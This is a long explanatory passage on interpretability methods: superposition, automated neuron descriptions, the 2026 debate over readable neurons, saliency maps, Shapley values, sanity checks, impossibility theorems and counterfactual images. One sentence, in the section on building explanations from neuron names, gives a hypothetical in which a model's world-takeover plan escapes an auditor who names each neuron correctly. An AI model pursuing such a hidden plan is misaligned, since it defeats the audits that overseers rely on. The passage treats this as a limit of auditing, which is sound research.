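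Sharing neurons is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is on in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.1 per cent of inputs. If each is on in 20 per cent, two or more coincide in about 26 per cent. Most properties of photographs and text are rare, since few pictures contain an albatross or a pool table. A network with more neurons also has room for many more arrows that are nearly at right angles, so each pair interferes less.

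Neither neuron in this example has a usable name. If the first one lies along A's arrow, it outputs 1.00 for A, 0.31 for B or E, and −0.81 for C or D. A list of what activates it would therefore mix A, B and E, even though the features are distinct directions on the plane. If real networks work like this, a method for generating explanations has to find the directions before it can name the features. Researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

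Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. A neuron might also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on that post imagines an observer who has never heard of entropy watching a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The observer would conclude that the quantity had two unrelated meanings.

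### Automated neuron description

By 2023, researchers had turned to language models, which process text in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI tried to use GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an earlier, weaker model. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Then, given only the description and some text, it predicted the activation on each token. The description's score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

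The table below shows a made-up case in which the description is "seabirds".

| | the | gull | left | the | garage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from the description | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A neuron that responds only to seabirds | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A neuron that also responds to garages | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.61 |

The description is true of both neurons, but it accounts for only half of what the second one does, and the score falls accordingly.

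About 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons (some 5,200) scored above 0.7, which means the guesses account for at least roughly half the variation in their activations. Human raters did no better with another model. According to Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

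A low score can mean that a neuron is unreadable, which is how many people interpreted such results. It can also mean that GPT-4 described a readable neuron badly, or that it described the neuron well but predicted its activity badly from that description. This method alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper on the cat-and-car neuron and started OpenAI's project on automated descriptions. In October 2026, after joining the AI startup Goodfire, he argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

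Cammarata had looked at the images for the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he asked what they might have in common and saw that a cat's face and the front of a car are both V-shaped. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers objects that nobody had listed and explains the exceptions. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

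The 2020 paper's other example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, so the network was not storing it there. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His largest experiment on image models concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the model with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Anthropic researchers had similarly found in 2022 that a different activation function raised the share of neurons that seemed to match human concepts.

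Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the main way to make up for a shortage of neurons, the smallest versions should contain the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, he found that their neurons covered coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is stronger evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 than the V shape, which concerns only one neuron, but it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as readable.

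In many recent language models, a neuron computes its activation by multiplying two numbers, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a "neuron pole", and Cammarata estimates the share of poles that are readable. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He cautions that the figures depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what the auditor regards as one thing.

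He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range step by step during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron fired on words with "pr", on some encoded web addresses, and on Bengali text. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of decoding the addresses, translating the Bengali, and finding "pr" words in both.

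### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

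The history of the "iy" neuron explains why it responds to both the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself", which is what Cammarata mainly wants to know. But an explanation generator has to name what caused the activation on a particular input. If the text contains "do it yourself", the entry "detects the letters iy" names a cause that isn't there. The generator would need an entry that lists the related patterns the neuron detects, and a way to decide which one applied.

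A loose standard also makes the claim hard to refute. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron. This was true of the V shape, but an auditor who assumes that every set of images has a common theme will probably find one, if only by making it vaguer. "Things with edges" would cover cats, cars and almost everything else. Such a description would fail to predict which pictures activate the neuron, and later work on language models has included predictions of this kind.

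### Tests on a larger language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts. A router in the model chooses a few of these experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token.

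They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions of the next token are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. If weak activations matter little, a neuron's description can leave them out, which supports Cammarata's decision to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations. But the loss is an average over many tokens, so a small rise does not rule out a large effect on a few decisions.

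They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they found few enough modes to list. This partly answers the objection about "iy", since a generator could keep one entry per mode.

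AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues checked in several ways:

- In the detection test, a second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The simulation test measured how far a description could replace the neuron. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and activations guessed from the description undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. This applied where the neuron's activation was high.
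- From the descriptions, it was also possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. The description "American states" would do well for the Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention any state. Testing with passages about Utah would show whether the neuron responds to Colorado in particular. A judge can also produce many false positives when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5 per cent of the passages that activate it and 5 per cent of those that don't. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the one that activates the neuron, but would also wrongly select about 50 others.

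The simulation test is more directly relevant to explanation, because it measures whether the described behaviour has the same effects as the real neuron. A description that passed would be largely faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The remaining 27 per cent is behaviour that affects the output but is missing from the description.

### What a neuron adds to the output

All these methods describe a neuron mainly by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute. An active neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. A neuron can respond to many things, but because its list is fixed, it can only move the total along one line, forwards or backwards.

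One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts. It fires in a question about a password-cracking tool, where "John" refers to John the Ripper, and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, where "John" refers to the author. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

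Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a dictionary of contributions would not need a separate vocabulary for every layer. The 1 per cent figure doesn't settle the argument about superposition, because it refers to individual occasions, and a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

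An explanation generator needs to describe both what a neuron does to the answer and what activates it. "John" correctly names the neuron's effect on the answer, but reporting that a neuron added "John" wouldn't explain why the model said "John". The generator would also have to report that the words about password cracking activated the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose each neuron by what activates it and what it contributes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods. The names were evidently accurate enough to be useful, although a neuron can be a good detector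 even if its name doesn't cover everything it does.

### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

As thezvi points out, the 1.7 per cent of 2023 is not comparable with the 90 per cent of 2026, though press reports on the dispute often set them side by side. The figures come from different models and measure different things. In 2023, a neuron counted as interpretable if a machine could guess its activations closely enough from a short description. In 2026, a pole counted if an auditor could identify one main job. The Titanic neuron, one of Cammarata's examples, might pass the 2026 test but fail the 2023 one. It activates strongly for the ship and weakly for things such as voyages in general and steam engines, and a machine guessing from the word "Titanic" would miss those weak activations.

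The 90 per cent figure is also a share of poles, not of neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would have a different job for each sign. A generator can still use the sign of an activation to choose the matching entry, but a count of whole neurons would give a figure lower than 90 per cent.

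A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined it with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. Because the neurons are the same, the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better descriptions, a more lenient standard, or both. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 method would show how much each contributed.

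The 2023 figure is therefore poor evidence that neurons are unreadable. The 2026 figures are better evidence that most neurons respond strongly to a few related things, but they come largely from Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire, a company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### The number of neurons per token

Even if every neuron had a name, an explanation could become too long to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, a figure taken from Tigges and colleagues. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent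 in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed a greater number of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
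| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The post also questions how far the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B applies elsewhere. The 7.8 per cent excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, although 12 per cent was enough when the study ranked all the neurons together. The neurons in experts also look unusually selective, perhaps because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

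These counts measure how many neurons a model uses, not whether any particular neuron has a clear meaning. They are also higher than an explanation needs, because keeping the loss low requires preserving grammar, spelling and everything else that goes into predicting text, while a person usually asks why the model chose one answer over another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one narrow task. That is far fewer than 286,000, but still many more than the one or two causes people normally give, so an explanation generator would have to select or group them.

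### From names to an explanation

Neurons in the last layer before the class scores are the easiest to use in an explanation, because each one adds its activation times a weight to every score. Suppose the bird classifier from earlier has three active neurons in that layer, all with accurate names. The table shows what they add to the scores for the albatross and the grebe, the bird with a similar white neck.

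| Neuron | Added to albatross | Added to grebe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 1.6 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| White neck | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Open sea | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Total score | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The sea contributes most to the albatross score, but nearly as much to the grebe score. So if the birdwatcher asks why the bird is an albatross instead of a grebe, the answer is the beak. Here the names are enough to select the cause, state it and explain how it led to the result.

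A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and weak activations add up. If a hundred weakly active neurons each favoured the albatross by 0.02, together they would contribute 2.0, as much as the gap between the two species. Naming them would be of little use, because no single neuron would make a noticeable difference.

In earlier layers, a neuron's effect can depend on other neurons. Suppose a later neuron adds two activations, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU. If both activations are 1, its output is 0.5, but if either is 0, its output is 0. Ablating either neuron removes the whole effect, so each appears fully responsible, but neither name explains the result alone. Nanda's worry about completeness partly concerns such combinations. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, so an auditor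 could name both neurons correctly and still overlook the plan.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. An explanation that mentions only one of these neurons may therefore describe a cause that could be removed without changing the answer.

Knowing a neuron's name also isn't enough to tell what made it fire on a particular photograph. "Hooked beak" might be accurate for nearly all photographs, but in this one the neuron could have responded to a hook on a fishing boat. To check, the generator has to trace the activation back to part of the picture, or someone has to cover the beak and see whether the activation falls.

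A user given a complete and correct account of the causes may still ask whether they were good reasons, as with the tetracycline rule. OpenAI's activation atlases showed that an image classifier told woks from frying pans partly by whether noodles were present. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the model 45 per cent of the time. "Noodles" is a clear name for a real cause of the label, and it shows that the classifier relies on something other than the pan. To find out why training made that connection, an engineer would have to look at the training photographs.

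## Heat maps, feature scores and counterfactual images

An explanation generator can score each part of the input by its importance to the output, instead of naming neurons. For the albatross, it might return the photograph with the beak tinted red and the sky left plain. This kind of picture is called a heat map or saliency map. If the inputs have names, like the income and debts on a loan application, the same methods produce a list of scores. Researchers call these scores attributions.

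### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest feature score is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class and x is the input. For each number in the photograph, it measures how fast the class score would change if that number rose slightly. A program can calculate it for all 150,528 numbers in one backward pass through the network, as in training. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient for each input is that input's weight.

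The gradient can miss a cause whose effect has reached its limit. Consider a tiny network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose x measures how hooked a bird's beak is, and a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the bird in the photograph has x = 2, the gradient is 0, because a slightly more hooked beak would not change the output. But with no hook at all, the output would be 0 instead of 1.

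Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline x̄ that represents the absence of the feature. For photographs, the baseline is often a black picture. The program moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ f′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

With a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

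The gradient therefore gives this input a score of 0, while integrated gradients gives it 1. Both scores are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, while integrated gradients measures the input's share of the difference in output from the baseline, so someone looking at a heat map has to know which of these the colours represent. The integrated gradients score also depends on the choice of baseline. From a baseline of 1.5 it would be 0, because f is flat between 1.5 and 2. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel always scores 0, because x − x̄ is 0, so the albatross's black back could be missing from the map even if the network relied on it.

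### Grad-CAM

Maps of single pixels often look like noise. Grad-CAM produces smoother ones by working with the last convolutional layer, which in Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network has 512 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions. The program first gives each channel k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel's activations A_k. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

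w_k = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A_k

map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

If two channels are active over the beak, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and activations of 4 and 3, the map's value there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Finally, the program stretches the map to the size of the photograph. Each grid position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the result is a soft patch of colour around the bird's head.

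### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values need only the network's outputs, so they also work on models whose insides are secret. To use LIME on a photograph, a separate program first divides it into, say, 30 regions. LIME makes several hundred copies, hides a random selection of regions in each, and records the network's score for every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores:

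score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₃₀z₃₀

Here z is 1 if a region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty for complicated explanations. Errors count more on copies that closely resemble the original. The weights become the scores on the heat map.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are features or regions, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i among n features is the average amount it adds, over every order in which the features could appear:

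φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. Suppose the albatross score is 0 when the generator hides everything, 1 with only the beak visible, 2 with only the sea, and 5 with both.

| Order | Beak adds | Sea adds |
|---|---|---|
| Beak, then sea | 1 | 4 |
| Sea, then beak | 3 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 3 |

The two Shapley values add up to 5, the whole score. But 2 of the 5 points appear only when the beak and the sea are visible together, and the Shapley values split those 2 points equally between the two regions. Someone who saw only the Shapley values would not learn that the regions work in combination.

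With 20 regions there are already 1,048,576 sets, so SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, usually estimates the scores from a sample. The scores can also depend on whether the program replaces an "absent" region with grey, a blur or pieces of other photographs.

### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of heat map methods that do not depend on how the maps look. Without such tests, it is easy to favor the method with the most convincing pictures, because nobody knows in advance what the correct heat map is. The tests are based on the reasoning that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if the map stays the same after that learning is destroyed.

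The weight test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of the image recogniser Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input. After every stage, the test recalculated the heat maps and measured how much they still resembled the originals. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation did not, even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which makes the pictures cleaner.

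Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible in the maps after several stages of randomization, and the maps scored as similar if the comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the label. When the comparison included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that a person glancing at the maps would miss.

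For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it might for a network trained on the correct labels.

The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge different ones are active and the edge stands out. This happens with both random and trained weights.

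### Replies to the randomization tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed some of the failures to the choice of pictures. If a photograph contains one centred object, a map of the trained network should highlight it, but a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps can then agree because of the photograph, so their agreement is not evidence about the method.

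Yona and Greenfeld built a task in which the correct map was known. Each picture combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs in an untrained network but only the espresso after training, so it passed the test of whether a map depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map must depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully designed version of the test may be so easy that both good and bad methods pass.

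Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise scores very well on the weight test, because the test gives high scores to dissimilar maps and two unrelated random maps have almost nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks also look rather like noise, which may partly explain their good scores.

They also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when weights are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. In ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass individual layers, the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomized one layer. This is a good reply to results from the early stages of the test, but not to those from the last stage,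 when no trained layer is left and the maps from guided backpropagation still look the same. Yona and Greenfeld's point about centred objects applies to that stage.

Binder and colleagues found that the ranking of methods almost reversed in a different test. They blurred the regions that a map marked as most important and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients.

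One drawback of covering parts of a picture is that the network receives images unlike any in its training. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this by retraining the network on pictures with the highlighted pixels removed. Several methods performed about as well as a random ranking of pixels. Later work found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort such results, and the size of the patches also matters.

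Researchers still use the weight test, with more caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns a classifier for medical images, shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. After the researchers randomised all the weights, the classifier's built-in map still had a similarity of 0.963 to the original on one measure, where 1 means identical, so it failed the test. But the areas marked as the most important tenth of the picture in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9 per cent, about what chance would produce, so the map passed on this second measure.

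Passing both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests is a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

### Bilodeau's theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP have two mathematical properties that seem to make them trustworthy. They are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. They are also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

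Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties do not help answer some of the questions people care about most. One is whether raising a feature's value would raise the model's output, which a rejected applicant would want to know when deciding what to change. Another is whether the model responds at all to a given feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

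The tiny network from earlier illustrates the proof. With a single input, completeness requires the score to be f(2) − f(0), whatever the function does between 0 and 2. Each function in the table is easy to build from one or two ReLUs.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score at x = 2 | Effect of a small increase at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
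| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | output rises |

A score of 1 is compatible with a rising, a falling and a flat output, and a score of 0 does not mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that they could construct such pairs for any feature of any example, provided the class of models is rich enough to bend away from the example. Ordinary ReLU networks are. They then considered every possible rule for drawing a conclusion from the scores. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the same for no. For any complete and linear method,

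sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin also reaches 1.

The mistake occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. By the theorem, that conclusion does not follow from the values.

A worst case may never arise in a trained network, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and posed both questions about 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient and LIME did much better on some tables of named features, but every method was near chance on photographs. The results for tables are harder to dismiss than those for photographs, which were a harsh test because the features were single pixels, and few people want to know what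 would happen if one pixel were brighter.

The theorem does not rule out every use of heat maps. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient also correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input, and a Shapley value correctly gives a feature's share of the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

More recent theory mostly extends this criticism. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative even if the model is known to be a decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, which involve assuming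 that the model belongs to a simpler class of functions. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) single out Shapley values as provably lacking in rigour and warn that they can mislead people in high-stakes decisions.

Feature scores can also be unstable when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a lending model trained 20 times from different random starting points. Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, and SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio first in the others. The paper proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful and stable. Similarly, an albatross's beak is both hooked and yellow, so one network might rely on its shape and another, equally accurate, on its color. A faithful explanation of one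 network would then be wrong about the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten watermark pixels, detecting an effect with a probability of over 90 per cent and never raising a false alarm. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the user needs a specific question before starting.

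### Whether heat maps help people predict a model

Many user studies of heat maps do not measure understanding. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the model. These ratings measure how plausible the maps seem to people. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses a more objective task, in which people see a heat map and a partly masked photograph and choose the object from a list. A map does well on this task if it exposes a recognisable part of the object, even if the network did not use that part.

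Weld and Bansal define intelligibility by whether people can predict what a model will do, which suggests a better test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such a test, using a classifier trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs. Because of the bias, a participant who relied on ordinary knowledge of dogs and wolves would predict the classifier's answers badly. Participants saw five examples with the classifier's answers, some of them with explanations, and then predicted its answers to seven new photographs. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with no explanation.

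This is a reason to worry about maps that fail the randomization tests. A map that outlines the animal looks like evidence that the classifier examined the animal, and a user who believes this may stop looking for the real cause. The study does not show that heat maps are harmful in general. When the classifier relies on the background, a faithful map that highlights the background could be what a participant needs to see.

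Other evaluations compare heat maps with experts' judgements. According to *AutoSIGHT* (2025), seven methods did poorly against human experts at marking signs of disease on chest X-rays, although Grad-CAM was the best of them. A mismatch is hard to interpret because the map may be wrong about the network, or it may correctly show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Using a larger network does not consistently make explanations better at locating the relevant part of an image, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

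### What a heat map of the beak leaves out

Suppose a heat map has passed every test and shows a red patch on the albatross's beak. The birdwatcher now knows where the evidence was, but not whether the network responded to the beak's hook, yellow colour, length or contrast with the sky.

Grad-CAM loses this information when it adds the channels together. For example, two networks might each have one channel that detects hooked shapes and another that detects yellow, with both channels having an activation of 4 over the beak.

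| | Weight of "hooked" | Weight of "yellow" | Value on the map | Effect of painting the beak blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | none |
| Network B | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | albatross score falls |

The maps are identical, but the networks would react differently to a blue beak. The birdwatcher will probably fill in the missing word and think "hooked beak", because that is what she would have looked for. If the network is B, her explanation is unfaithful even though the map is faithful.

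In terms of the three steps of an explanation, a heat map identifies a place in the image but not a cause. It also shows little of how the cause led to the result, beyond the strength and sometimes the direction of its effect. The program can take account of a foil by scoring pixels by their effect on the albatross score minus the grebe score. The resulting map would show which places distinguish the two species, but not which properties of those places do so.

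Heat maps are most useful when the network should not have used anything in the highlighted area. If a map of a chest X-ray highlights the hospital's watermark instead of the lungs, a doctor can see what is wrong without knowing which property of the watermark mattered. To tell whether the network used a hooked shape or a colour, an explanation generator must link the activations to a concept, which methods such as concept vectors try to do.

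### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. It seems to supply something a heat map lacks, a statement of what would have to be different. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) discusses an example from Sandra Wachter and colleagues, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at an income of £45,000. The applicant can understand this explanation without knowing anything about the model.

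To find a counterfactual, a program looks for a new input x′ that the model f assigns to a different class y′, and that is as close as possible to the original x:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

The distance d might be the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the Manhattan distance (the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs).

Browne and Swift point out that researchers had been solving the same problem since 2014 to produce adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Weld and Bansal reproduce a well-known example, in which an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda makes an image recogniser label it "gibbon".

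Such small changes can work because a photograph contains so many numbers. In the earlier example, the albatross score led the grebe score by 2 points. Suppose that raising or lowering any of the 150,528 numbers by one step, on a scale from 0 to 255, can reduce that lead by 0.0001 points. If a program moves every number one step in the right direction, nobody would notice the difference in the picture, but the effects add up to about 15 points. That is more than the 2-point lead, so the label changes to "western grebe".

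This counterfactual is accurate, because the network would have labeled the image "western grebe" if the 150,528 numbers had been slightly different. But the birdwatcher wanted an answer like "if the beak had been straight".

Wachter and colleagues knew about adversarial examples and thought the choice of distance was part of the problem. They preferred a version of the Manhattan distance, which favours changing a few inputs over changing many. The table compares three changes to the photograph, and we assume each is enough to change the label.

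| Change | Numbers changed | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by one step | 150,528 | 388 | 150,528 |
| A straight beak (400 pixels, each number moves by 60) | 1,200 | 2,078 | 72,000 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 3 | 442 | 765 |

The invisible noise is closest to the original image by Euclidean distance. By Manhattan distance, the straight beak is closer than the noise, as Wachter and colleagues would hope, but the single-pixel change is far closer still. Browne and Swift cite experiments in which changing one pixel was enough to change the label of most of the images tested.

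Wachter and colleagues also suggested that adversarial images are not possible worlds, since no camera would produce them. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying because manipulated pictures are common, and some adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and then photographed.

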